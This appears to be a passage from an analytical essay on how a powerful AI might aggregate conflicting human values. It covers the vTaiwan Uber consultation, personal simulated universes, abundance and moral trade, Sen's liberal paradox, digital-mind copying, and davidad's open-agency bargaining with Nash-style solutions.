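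The merging of the groups is weaker evidence of reconciliation than it sounds. Moats and Tseng obtained daily data showing four groups on 15 July, the first official day of voting, three the next day and two the day after. The program recalculates the number of groups with every new vote or comment, as Tang explained in an interview on archive.tw (2018), so rapid changes are unsurprising while there are few votes. The two remaining groups were roughly Uber's supporters and its opponents, and both were still there at the end. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two distinct camps, when their opinions formed more of a spectrum, may have hardened the division. They cannot prove this, but they note that the split slightly preceded the comments that most clearly took sides.

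Tang also says Uber's opponents toned down their demand after a week and supported a call for the ministry to act against unlicensed vehicles. That call closely matches a statement that, according to Moats and Tseng, a moderator had posted on 30 June, before the official voting began. The opponents may have rallied behind this existing, milder statement rather than softening their own demand.

The agreement on Chen's statement still matters, because skilful wording uncovered common ground that a yes-or-no poll would have missed. Small and colleagues found that the two sides disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners and whether Uber was sufficiently regulated, but agreed that the taxi service could improve, and agreed on insurance and fair rules. But someone who supported better taxis could want Uber either banned or legalised. Participants never voted on a complete settlement,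 so they never said whether it kept enough of their own view. By Goertzel and Pitt's definition, the consultation produced material for a blend, but not a blend itself.

The organisers then held a public meeting on 27 August. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2015), the presenter acknowledged that some of the six joint recommendations contradicted one another. The transport ministry's representative argued that UberX was a high-grade illegal taxi and that Taiwan, unlike many countries that had admitted Uber, already had too many taxis. Uber's representative picked out results to show that both groups wanted new regulations.

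### What the government did

According to an article that Nishio also excerpts, the government had promised to act on each point of consensus or explain why it could not yet do so. Moats and Tseng report that the ministry revised several clauses of the rules, and Tang says that taxis no longer have to be yellow and may charge more when demand is high. Rural carers can also form co-operatives that carry passengers under the same law.

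The dispute with Uber lasted much longer. In December 2016, sixteen months after the meeting, the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger services from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, as Fortune (2016) reported. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2016) listed the ministry's main demands as regulation, tax and insurance, all of which had come up in the consultation. In *Dear Taiwan, please regulate ridesharing* (2016), Uber was still asking for rules of its own.

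Uber then worked through car-rental companies until the ministry banned that too, in a 2019 rule known as the "Uber Clause". Uber complained that the ministry had ignored 7,000 public comments. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that Uber opposed the rule but agreed to work with licensed taxis. Of about 12,000 Uber drivers, 7,000 to 8,000 had obtained taxi permits, and about 1,000 were unwilling to join the taxi programme. Tang says that social norms, not force, turned Uber into a taxi company, but the fines and the ban make that hard to accept as a full explanation. The settlement resembles the consensus, since Uber's cars now follow taxi rules and taxis have adopted some of Uber's methods, but the state had to impose part of it over Uber's objections.

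Under a sovereign AI, no outside government could enforce a settlement or correct a bad one. Taiwan could also take its time, because existing law applied during the debate, and it could amend the rules in 2019 after the earlier ones had failed. The question was unusually suitable for blending because almost everyone wanted safe, convenient transport, and most of the conflict was over how to provide it and who should earn money from it. People who disagree about religion or the treatment of animals may have no such shared aim. An AI that governs everything would also face thousands of questions at once, and a blend that works for taxis may conflict with one that works for city planning. The Uber case is therefore good evidence that opponents can find more common ground than they expect, but it does little to show that they could agree on a complete set of goals.

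Taiwan kept using the process for similarly limited questions, including online alcohol sales and the sharing of sexual images without consent. By February 2018 it had handled 26 cases, and g0v claimed that 80% of them had led to decisive government action. Small and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Polis had become part of a successor platform, Join, and that half of Taiwan's citizens subscribed to it. *vTaiwan*, an undated page from the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, lists vTaiwan as ongoing and says that staff from the relevant agencies must take part.

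## Personal universes and the argument from abundance, from 2019

A blend works only if people with opposing views accept the same text. In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) proposed that an AI give each person a separate simulated world, run according to that person's values alone, so that no shared result is needed. He splits the problem of giving an AI human values into learning what each person values, merging the results, and building a system that acts on them. He assumes that somebody will solve the learning problem, and he leaves the building aside. He removes the merging step because he thinks it is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests.

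Personal universes would give each of the three blocs a world under its favourite policy, with utilities of 10, 9 and 5, compared with 7, 6 and 4 under Q. No single policy in the table does as well for all three. But these utilities assume that each bloc cares only about the policy it lives under. Suppose 4 of bloc 1's 10 points for P come from knowing that bloc 3 has to live under P too. A separate world is then worth only 6 to bloc 1, so it would rather have everyone live under Q, which is worth 7 to it.

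### Life in a personal universe

Yampolskiy expects simulations to become so good that the people inside cannot tell them from physical reality. He suggests a test in which someone explores an environment, possibly a whole universe with inhabitants, and tries to work out whether it is synthetic. To enter a simulation, people could have a computer run a copy of their mind, or they could receive simulated experiences while robots looked after their body. A copied mind would be easier to back up, modify or return to earlier memories, but someone who kept their body would have a stronger claim to be the same person as before.

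The world would keep adjusting to its owner's extrapolated wishes. It needn't be pleasant or fair, since some people want danger and difficulty, and the owner could be a king, a slave or a villain. It could have an "undo button" for actions the owner regrets. Owners could visit one another, and two people who agreed on a set of values could share a world. The shared world would suit each of them slightly less well, so Yampolskiy wants them to have a "divorce" option. People who share a world face the merging problem again, but unlike the subjects of a single ruler, they chose each other and can leave.

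The proposal relies heavily on the AI already understanding each person. For early versions that don't, Yampolskiy suggests stating wishes in precise language. He quotes a wish for immortality from a defunct project that tried to write such wishes safely. It specifies how fast the body heals, how many days of illness a year are acceptable, and what the person must say five times to become younger or die. He concedes that even this wording is far from foolproof.

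### What somebody still has to decide

The simulations have to run on physical computers. Yampolskiy imagines a superintelligence that acts as an "operating system" for the physical world, dividing resources among the simulations and protecting them from sabotage. This would still be a sovereign AI, but it would have far fewer controversial decisions to make, because it wouldn't need one policy on religion or schooling for everybody. It would still need an aggregation rule to decide, on everyone's behalf, how much computing power each person gets, who may enter whose world, and what people may do there.

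Yampolskiy also claims that the damage from an AI failure will stay inside one simulated universe. That may be true of an AI that runs a single world, but a failure of the AI that runs the computers could harm everybody. He leaves the security of the hardware to future work.

Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best for people to forget they live in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. But someone who has forgotten that the computers exist cannot complain about how the AI runs them, or notice that a neighbour has received a thousand times more computing power. People could choose to remember, but then they would know that most of their friends were simulated. Some people would also mind living in a "fake" world, however convincing it was, and he says researchers should study how living in one would affect them.

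The most serious question is whether the simulated friends have experiences. Yampolskiy assumes they are philosophical zombies, beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. Nobody knows whether such beings are possible. If behaving exactly like a person requires having experiences, then a villain's victims really suffer, and a personal universe is a dictatorship over everyone else in it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) propose the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. To follow this principle, the AI would have to search every world for conscious victims and overrule the owners who hurt them.

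It could avoid this by allowing only crude characters. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how hard to achieve is eutopia* points out that simulating a mind takes a lot of computing power, while simulating its surroundings takes relatively little because the computer can skip irrelevant detail. Worlds with few minds would therefore take relatively little computing power to run. But anyone who wanted real company would need other real people, whose wishes might conflict with theirs.

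Yampolskiy claims that his scheme is better for every possible agent except those who want other people's worlds to suit their occupants less well. That exception covers people who want to hurt others, and he acknowledges that they might try to sabotage the simulations. It arguably covers many decent people too. A mother whose adult son chose a world of constant pain would want to change it, even though it was exactly what he wanted.

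### Twelve stars each

Personal universes are one version of the more general idea that people have much less to fight over when there is plenty for everyone. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of two people who each want at least one apple. With two apples they have no disagreement, but with only one, conflict may be inevitable. Sarma concludes that an AI could satisfy people who still disagree, and that its chances of doing so depend on its resources.

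A superintelligence might have vast resources. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, or about 12 for each of the 8.2 billion people alive. How much this abundance would reduce conflict depends on how utility grows with resources. Suppose utility is logarithmic, so that a person gains one point each time their resources increase tenfold. The table below measures resources as energy use, assigns zero points to today's average of about 2,400 watts per person, and assumes every star is as bright as the Sun.

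| A person's share | Utility |
|---|---|
| Ten times today's energy | 1 |
| One star | 23.2 |
| Twelve stars | 24.3 |
| All 100 billion stars | 34.2 |

The first star provides about two thirds of the utility of owning the whole galaxy. If someone with twelve stars would fall back to today's level after a failed attempt to seize the rest, trying would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 71%, which is the utility of twelve stars (24.3) divided by that of the galaxy (34.2). Hardly anyone would have such good odds against eight billion others, so nearly everyone should be content to keep their share. If utility were proportional to resources, any chance better than one in 8.2 billion would be enough.

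Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom apply similar reasoning to humans and digital minds, some of which might be "super-beneficiaries" that get far more well-being than any human from the same resources. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that, from an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. The logarithmic scale gives a slightly lower figure of 84%, because cutting a person's twelve stars to 0.01% of that amount lowers the score from 24.3 points to 20.3.

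This is a strong argument for sharing if people's utilities level off. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that they would. It predicts that decision-makers will be millions or even billions of times richer than we are, and that once they have nearly satisfied the wants that level off, they will spend the rest on wants that don't.

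Suppose someone's utility is 10 times the base-10 logarithm of their resources, plus one point for every million units. With a thousand units, the logarithmic part is worth 30 points and the linear part a thousandth of a point. With a billion units, the logarithmic part is worth 90 points and the linear part 1,000. This person would accept a modest share while poor but bargain hard for more once rich. Forethought notes that the result of a bargain can therefore depend on when people make it. On this view, designers who want to avoid conflict may do better to settle the bargain before abundance arrives than to wait for it.

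The extra wealth may not go to good causes. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Forethought treats this as only weak evidence that much greater wealth wouldn't make people much more generous. It also argues that disagreements hidden by scarcity may appear once people have plenty. People with very different ideas of a good life agree on curing diseases and ending poverty, because health and money are useful for almost any purpose. Once those goals are met, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences would want increasingly different worlds.

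### What more resources cannot settle

The next table covers two rivals who want the same kind of thing and split all resources equally. It shows the utility each gets from half, as a percentage of the utility of having everything. In the logarithmic case, one unit of resources has a utility of zero.

| What each rival wants | 1,000 units in total | 1,000,000 units in total |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount, 600 units | 0% | 100% |
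| More, with logarithmic utility | 90% | 95% |
| More, in proportion to resources | 50% | 50% |
| To have more than the other | 0% | 0% |
| Everything used in one way | 0% | 0% |

Growth removes the conflict between people who each need a fixed amount and reduces the conflict between people with logarithmic utility. It does not change the other three conflicts.

Preferences that grow in proportion to resources can be selfish. Forethought gives the examples of someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and someone who wants as many shrines to their own image as possible. Other people hold moral views of this form and want to create as much happiness as they can. Forethought's companion essay *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. On such a moral view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way but left the other galaxies unused would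 achieve only one 20-billionth of the value possible. Someone who held the view would give up a guaranteed utopia in our solar system for a 0.001% chance of a nearly perfect universe, even if losing the gamble meant extinction.

Such people would still have a reason to share. If fighting destroyed a tenth of everything, an even chance of winning the remainder would be worth 45% of the total, which is less than the 50% they would get from an equal split. But this reason depends on the damage fighting does, and it applies equally in a poor world.

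Growth can't satisfy everyone who wants rank, because only one person can be the richest. A simulation could let each of eight billion people believe that they were, which would satisfy those who only want the experience of status, but not those who want to outrank actual rivals. The desire for unique objects is slightly easier to satisfy. Forethought describes a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could acquire most of them with a tiny part of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. But some owners refuse to sell even now, and abundance could make this worse, since an owner who already has everything money can buy has little reason to accept an offer. Abundance also wouldn't resolve the conflict between the two men who want to build different temples from the same stones.

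Some people want the whole universe to be of one kind. *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, a forum exchange about the Forethought essays, contrasts two views. On the "humanity forever" view, a future run by AI successors might seem empty. On the "worthy successor" view, a great future must be radically different from humanity. If each side only wanted a large civilisation of its own kind, each could take half the galaxies. This split would fail if one side could not tolerate the other kind existing anywhere.

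A milder moral view can have much the same effect if it limits how much value good things can add and counts bad things separately. After a certain point, more happy worlds would hardly improve the total, but every cruel one would still make it worse. Forethought concludes that on such a view, a mostly great future must contain essentially nothing bad. One personal universe with a real victim could then matter more than billions of happy ones.

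### Sen's liberal paradox

The table omits preferences about how other people live because they aren't about amounts. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that these preferences can conflict with personal freedom even when nothing is scarce. He imposed three conditions on a rule that turns people's rankings of outcomes into society's ranking.

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
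- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does society.
- At least two people each have some personal matter on which their own preference decides society's.

The last condition is very weak. Sen's examples of personal matters are the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Yet he showed that any rule that meets all three conditions will sometimes rank outcomes in a circle, so that every option ranks below some other.

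The prude and the libertine with one scandalous book are such a case. The prude would rather leave it unread than read it, so society must rank "nobody reads it" above "the prude reads it". The libertine would rather read it than leave it unread, so society must rank "the libertine reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both prefer "the prude reads it" to "the libertine reads it", so society must rank them in that order too, which makes its ranking circular.

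The two personal matters here share an outcome, "nobody reads it", but the proof doesn't depend on that. Suppose one person decides between w and x, and another decides between y and z. The first ranks the outcomes z, w, x, y from best to worst, and the second ranks them x, y, z, w. Their personal decisions put w above x and y above z. Both prefer x to y and z to w. Society must therefore rank w above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w.

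Personal universes can produce the same problem. Suppose Anna is religious and Ben is not, and each has a world that can be devout or secular. Anna gains 1 point if her own world is devout and 3 if Ben's is. Ben gains 1 point if his own world is secular and 3 if Anna's is.

| Anna's world | Ben's world | Anna's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devout | Secular | 1 | 1 |
| Secular | Devout | 3 | 3 |
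| Devout | Devout | 4 | 0 |
| Secular | Secular | 0 | 4 |

If Anna and Ben each control their own world, hers is devout, his is secular, and they get 1 point each. They would both get 3 points if each lived by the other's beliefs. More computing power wouldn't change any of the scores in the table. An AI that always makes Pareto improvements would have to impose this absurd swap, while an AI that leaves them in charge of their own worlds would have to reject something they both prefer.

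One way out is to hope that people don't have such preferences, so that the rule needn't handle every possible ranking. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds that the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom leads to a version of the same paradox, and argues that restricting preferences in this way is not an easy escape. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the paradox can still arise when the rule allows for people who understand the same events in different ways, which some had hoped might weaken it.

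The AI could instead ignore preferences about other people's personal affairs. This seems right for Anna and Ben. The AI would give up the extra points, but both would live by their own beliefs, which is the purpose of having separate worlds. As with Cederborg's veto, the hard part is deciding which affairs are personal. Ben is meddling if he wants Anna to stop praying, but if he wants her not to torture a conscious character in her world, he has a moral concern about a third party, and the AI would make a terrible mistake by ignoring it.

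Anna and Ben could also agree to swap. The agreement would respect their freedom when they signed it, but Anna would still rather live in a devout world, so she would have a reason to break it every day. Somebody would have to watch how she lived and stop her from praying. Such enforcement is more alarming under a sovereign AI because the AI could do it perfectly.

### Moral trade

Many agreements between people with different values are much less strange. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord uses that term for trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally but wouldn't find it hard to give up meat. Victoria, who cares somewhat about poverty, agrees to give 1% of her income to fight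 it if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for a larger gain by their own standards.

Trade is possible even between people who are directly opposed on an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. They needn't agree on how effective the campaigns are. If each believes their own side uses money twice as well as the other, each will value the two campaign donations together the same as $500 for their own side. The trade is still worthwhile for both if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

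A superintelligence could arrange such trades on an enormous scale. Forethought imagines a majority who want a good ordinary life and a smaller group who want the greatest total happiness. If the majority took the Milky Way and the smaller group took every other reachable galaxy, each would get almost everything it wanted, even if one had started with much less power. Groups can also trade if they care about different places, or if one wants resources soon and another is willing to wait. Sometimes they can use the same resources, as when people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom create a society of beings who might be both blissful and wise.

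The best trading partners are people who care about different things. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Claudia could probably make a good bargain with either of them. Annie and Bob have little to offer each other because nobody can worship both gods at once. Two groups that want to fill the universe with slightly different kinds of happiness would have the same difficulty. Trade therefore helps least in the conflicts that abundance also fails to resolve, which are between people who always want more resources and would use them in incompatible ways.

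Ord says a moral trade requires two kinds of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has stopped eating meat, and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Receipts, penalties or deposits can help with the first problem, and Forethought expects superintelligence to go further by making contracts that nobody can break. Ord considers the second problem harder, since even Paul may not know what he would have done. An AI that could extrapolate people well enough might tell Victoria, but then the trade would depend on one of the predictions that critics of coherent extrapolated volition distrust.

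Moral trade can also make things worse for outsiders, since a trade only has to look good to the people who take part. Ord thinks this would rarely outweigh the benefits if people of all views traded. His view is reasonable where most people have something to offer, but less reassuring if a few people own the galaxy and the rest have nothing to trade.

### Threats and bans

Ord mentions a man who starts eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop, which is already close to a threat. Forethought describes a clearer threat. Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. She needn't want to hurt animals, unlike the hostile people whose sincere wishes gave them bargaining power in a lottery. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

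Threats that people carry out can destroy most of the value of the future. Suppose the worst use of some resources is 50 times as bad as the best use is good. If people spend 2% of all resources on carrying out threats and use the other 98% perfectly, the total is 0.98 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02, which is slightly worse than nothing. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who are too decent to make threats could lose most of what they own to people who make them. Abundance doesn't help, because it also gives people more resources to threaten with.

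The sovereign AI could forbid threats, but Forethought is not convinced that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. The AI would also have to distinguish threats from offers. Victoria's payment buys an improvement if Paul would otherwise have gone on eating meat, but he is extorting money from her if he eats meat only to be paid for stopping. The difference depends on what he would have done if she had never offered to pay, which is the question Ord found hard to settle.

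A majority can block good trades by banning what a minority values. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which someone who cares only about pleasure might see as a ban on the best goods available. A majority that controlled the operating system could impose similar bans in anyone's personal universe. The designers could prevent this by guaranteeing in advance each person's control over their own world, but they would still need exceptions for worlds with victims.

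### Copies and shares per head

Twelve stars each is a generous share only while the number of people stays roughly the same. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves in much less time than it takes to raise a child. If the population doubled every year and the whole galaxy were available immediately, there would be less than one star per person after four years. After about 81 years, each person's share would be down to the 2,400 watts that the average person uses today. Expanding into space cannot keep up for long. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and repeated doubling eventually overtakes that.

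Yampolskiy suggests copying a person at several points in life and giving each copy its own simulation. He presents this as a way to have more experiences, but if each copy is a person, each has a claim to a full share. Shulman and Bostrom put forward a principle that beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. Under that principle, the original person would have no better claim than the copies.

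Shulman and Bostrom show how this could ruin an ordinary welfare system. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income. As digital minds multiply, the payment falls below what a human needs to survive, towards the much smaller amount that a digital mind needs. Humans may do even worse if the government instead pays whoever would benefit most. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, giving it to the digital minds would support 120 times as much life, so humans would get nothing.

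Some of this pressure comes simply from how many digital minds there could be. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals who use resources unusually well, but then count the ability to multiply quickly as a way of becoming one. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because limits on copying would protect humans from being outnumbered but wouldn't settle what we owe to a single mind that could benefit a million times more from a star than any of us could.

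To defend such limits, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably respond with quotas, or require parents to set aside enough money for each child first. Copies could also divide their creator's share, as they might have to divide the creator's vote. Someone with twelve stars who made eleven copies would then have one star, as would each copy. Nobody else would lose anything, but the rule lets parents create children who are poor from birth through no fault of their own, and it permanently favours the families of people who were alive when the AI divided the stars.

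The limits would have to be in place before copying began, because afterwards the AI could enforce them only by taking resources from minds that already existed. They would also have to last once humans were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. They recognise that it may be wrong to design minds to consent, just as many people would object to genetically engineering children to support their parents' privileges. The same method could produce almost unanimous consent to any division of the galaxy, so the consent would be no evidence that the division was fair.

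## Stakeholder bargaining in open-agency designs, from 2022

Personal universes would still need one AI to run the computers. In *The Open Agency Model*, the engineer Eric Drexler doubts that very capable AI has to be a single agent that makes and carries out its own plans. Large language models can produce many different answers to a request, and people discard most of them. Drexler would organise larger tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug, in a similar way. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. He calls this arrangement an open agency.

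One powerful model could fill several of these roles, but Drexler thinks it matters that a plan has to pass from one system to another in a form the second can follow, because this gives people a chance to read it. A single agent could keep its plan hidden. People can also give an agency a new goal with each request, whereas they may get only one chance to set a dominant agent's goal. Commenters objected that human decisions might make an agency too slow to stop a hostile AI, and that its parts might compete for bigger budgets even if each behaved well on its own. Drexler accepts that preventing dangerous AI may require human coordination that is hard to achieve. He doesn't explain whose goals should go into the requests when people disagree.

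### Davidad's architecture

In December 2022, David Dalrymple, whose Pareto rule Cederborg criticised, proposed a procedure for this in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published under the name davidad. It appeared shortly before Drexler's essay, but Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), trace its name and many of its ideas to Drexler. The procedure has seven main steps.

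1. Representatives of the stakeholders agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.
2. AI "modellers" turn scientific knowledge into a formal model of the world, and people check it piece by piece. Since much remains uncertain, it is really a large set of models, and a plan has to be safe even in the worst of them.
3. AI "elicitors" help people express their wishes in the language of the world model. Some elicitors look for futures that satisfy every recorded wish but that people would hate, so that people can correct the record.
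4. A preference record, similar to the software that programmers use to track changes to code, stores the wishes and who has reviewed them. When the world model changes, people have to update the wishes that depend on it.
5. A learning system searches for policies that do well under many different weightings of the wishes. A policy here is a complete plan for how the AI will act in each situation.
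6. A bargaining solver calculates each stakeholder's utility under each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal compromise. If the compromise involves chance, the random numbers come from a public source that anybody can check.
7. The stakeholders receive reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it. They then vote on whether to deploy it.

A designer who follows Harsanyi has to choose the weights before the AI makes its plan. Davidad postpones the choice by having the system plan under many sets of weights and letting the solver pick from the results. But the final vote still uses weights. He describes it as a weighted majority vote, or whatever procedure a weighted majority prefers to it. If the solver proposed Q, blocs 1 and 2 could therefore keep voting it down in the hope of getting P.

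### A stopgap with minimum guarantees

Davidad wants an AI that can protect people from dangerous AI systems while researchers look for something better. He does not try to work out what humanity would ultimately want. The AI would have to satisfy a formal specification that rules out some of the worst outcomes and guarantees a minimum of good ones. For example, it might guarantee that everyone keeps enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. He compares this to the law, which has reduced bad behaviour by drawing clear lines around some of it.

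Kolly and Segerie report that Davidad also compares the approach to protecting people's hearing, which you can do by keeping sound below 80 decibels even if you understand nothing about music. The AI would similarly protect the boundaries between people and their surroundings. Davidad thinks this could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because the AI would have to cross the boundary of a person's body to treat it. An AI that allowed deaths it could prevent would make a poor permanent ruler. Davidad agrees that humanity will eventually need a more ambitious way to learn or discover values, since settling for the minimum forever would waste most of what the future could hold.

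The AI's mandate would also expire, because the designers would make its reward negative if it kept acting past a deadline. Davidad describes this as a shutdown timer rather than a shutdown button. He suggests that the founding coalition might limit the top-level policy to some number of decades. Kolly and Segerie give a week as an example, and say davidad is optimistic about finding a specification that keeps people safe for a few weeks. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky.

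A deadline gives losing groups another chance to negotiate, which a permanent sovereign would not. But the first policy may change who is powerful when the next negotiation begins, especially if it lasts for decades and includes building infrastructure across the planet. The solver also still has to settle the dispute among the three blocs, because even P meets the minimum guarantee by leaving bloc 3 no worse off than the status quo.

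### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

Davidad's post doesn't specify the solver's formula. In a May 2023 roadmap to which davidad contributed, Turan, Collins and colleagues favour the formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Such a formula, called a bargaining solution, picks one of the possible agreements, given the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the talks fail. Nash assumed that the parties could agree on lotteries and that at least one agreement would make all of them better off. He wanted a formula with four properties.

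- The agreement is Pareto-optimal.
- If the parties are in interchangeable positions, they get equal utilities.
- Changing the unit or the zero point of one party's utility scale doesn't change the agreement.
- Removing agreements that the formula would not have picked doesn't change its pick.

He proved that only one formula has all four. It picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains, where each party's gain is its utility under the agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point.

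The status quo gives every bloc zero, so the products are 10 × 9 × 0 = 0 for P, 7 × 6 × 4 = 168 for Q and 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 for R. Nash's formula picks Q, even if lotteries are allowed. Because the formula multiplies the blocs' gains, it compares changes in those gains as percentages. Moving from R to Q raises bloc 1's gain by 40% and bloc 2's by 20%, and cuts bloc 3's by 20%. This multiplies the product by 1.4 × 1.2 × 0.8, or about 1.34, so Q beats R. Doubling every number in bloc 3's column would double all three products and Q would still win, but it would switch the option with the highest plain sum of utilities from P to Q.

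The formula therefore avoids the interpersonal comparisons that a weighted sum needs. It also rules out P, because a party that gains nothing makes the whole product zero. But this protection is limited. If P were worth 1.9 to bloc 3 instead of 0, P's product would be 171 and P would beat Q, even though bloc 3 would get less than half of what Q gives it.

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth property with monotonicity, which requires that if new possibilities allow one party to get more at every level of utility for the other, the first party must not end up with less. Together with Nash's first three properties, monotonicity determines a unique formula for two parties. Each gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point.

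For the three blocs, the largest possible gains are 10, 9 and 5.

| | Bloc 1's share of its best gain | Bloc 2's share | Bloc 3's share | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Q | 70% | 67% | 80% | 168 |
| R | 50% | 56% | 100% | 125 |

No policy gives all three blocs the same share. A natural substitute for equal shares is to maximize the smallest share, which again selects Q.

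The two approaches differ more once lotteries are allowed. Suppose the representatives remove P before the bargaining starts. Nash's formula picks Q for certain with or without P. With P available, raising the smallest share gives a 12% chance of P and an 88% chance of Q. Without P, it gives a 59% chance of Q and a 41% chance of R, and bloc 3's expected utility rises from 3.5 to 4.4. Blocs 1 and 2 lose because their shares are no longer measured against the 10 and 9 they might have had under P. Under the smallest-share approach, a group could improve its position by getting an extravagant proposal onto the agenda, even one with little chance of success.

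### The power of the disagreement point

Suppose bloc 1 owns most of the world's computing power and could secure a utility of 6 alone if the talks failed, while the others would get zero. Bloc 1 would now reject R, which gives it only 5. Among lotteries between P and Q, the Nash product is largest with a 42% chance of P and a 58% chance of Q. Bloc 3's expected utility falls from 4 to about 2.3, although each bloc values P, Q and R as much as before.

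The next table shows what Nash's formula picks at four disagreement points when lotteries are allowed.

| Utilities of blocs 1, 2, 3 if talks fail | Agreement | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Q for certain | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 42% P, 58% Q | 8.3 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 21% Q, 79% R | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 8.3, 7.7, 1.7 (a random bloc decides) | 57% P, 43% Q | 8.7 | 7.7 | 1.7 |

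Switching formulas would hardly help bloc 3. In the second row, maximising the smallest share gives a 39% chance of P, and bloc 3 gets 2.4 instead of 2.3. Bloc 3 could gain far more by disputing the disagreement point than the formula. Bloc 2 has no power of its own but benefits from bloc 1's, because the two blocs have the same favourite policy.

The last row uses the "random dictator" lottery, which also underlies Wei Dai's scheme and Bostrom's parliament. Davidad used it as the disagreement point in his code for bargaining between two parties. The lottery gives cruel people bargaining power. His minimum guarantees could limit that power if they also bound the winner, because nobody could then use a win to ruin another person's life.

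Davidad's reviewers would compare the solver's proposal with the predicted course of the world without it. That baseline is realistic, but it carries existing inequalities of power into the agreement. If the designers ignored bloc 1's alternative and set everyone's baseline to zero, the solver would propose Q. Bloc 1 would get 7 from Q, so it should still prefer signing to walking away with 6. But if it could get 8 on its own, it would walk away and leave the solver with nothing to govern.

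### Who the stakeholders are

Kolly and Segerie worry that the plan replaces the problem of giving an AI the right values with a political bargain. They ask whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies, generations or people from the future. They also ask how to represent and weight each one, and how to evaluate its gains and losses.

The answers can change the result even under a formula that treats all parties alike. Suppose bloc 3 consists of three countries that want the same thing, and the designers admit each country as a separate party. The product for Q is then 7 × 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 2,688, and the product for R is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125, so R wins instead of Q. The designers could correct for this by giving each of the three countries a third of a vote, which in Nash's formula means taking the cube root of its gain. But they would then be choosing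 weights, as they would for a weighted sum.

Davidad's reply, in an annex to Kolly and Segerie's essay, concedes much of this. He says anyone who imposes his architecture must also say something substantive about who gets high bargaining power, and mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as examples. These bodies already have ways to choose members and settle disputes. But they are mostly national, so someone would still have to decide how much weight each country gets. Future people and animals also can't elect anyone.

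Turan and colleagues suggest a simple way to start measuring gains and losses. The system asks people which features of a decision they care about and proposes a numerical measure for each. For fairness, it might propose the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. People then say how much each measure matters to them. This is practical for a city budget, but it leaves a lot out. Someone who objects to an unfair process may not care about the Gini coefficient, and a simple weighting can't represent the view that a temple must never be demolished. Davidad would also let stakeholders use different models of the world, which respects disagreements about facts but brings back Critch and Russell's problem of whose beliefs deserve more weight.

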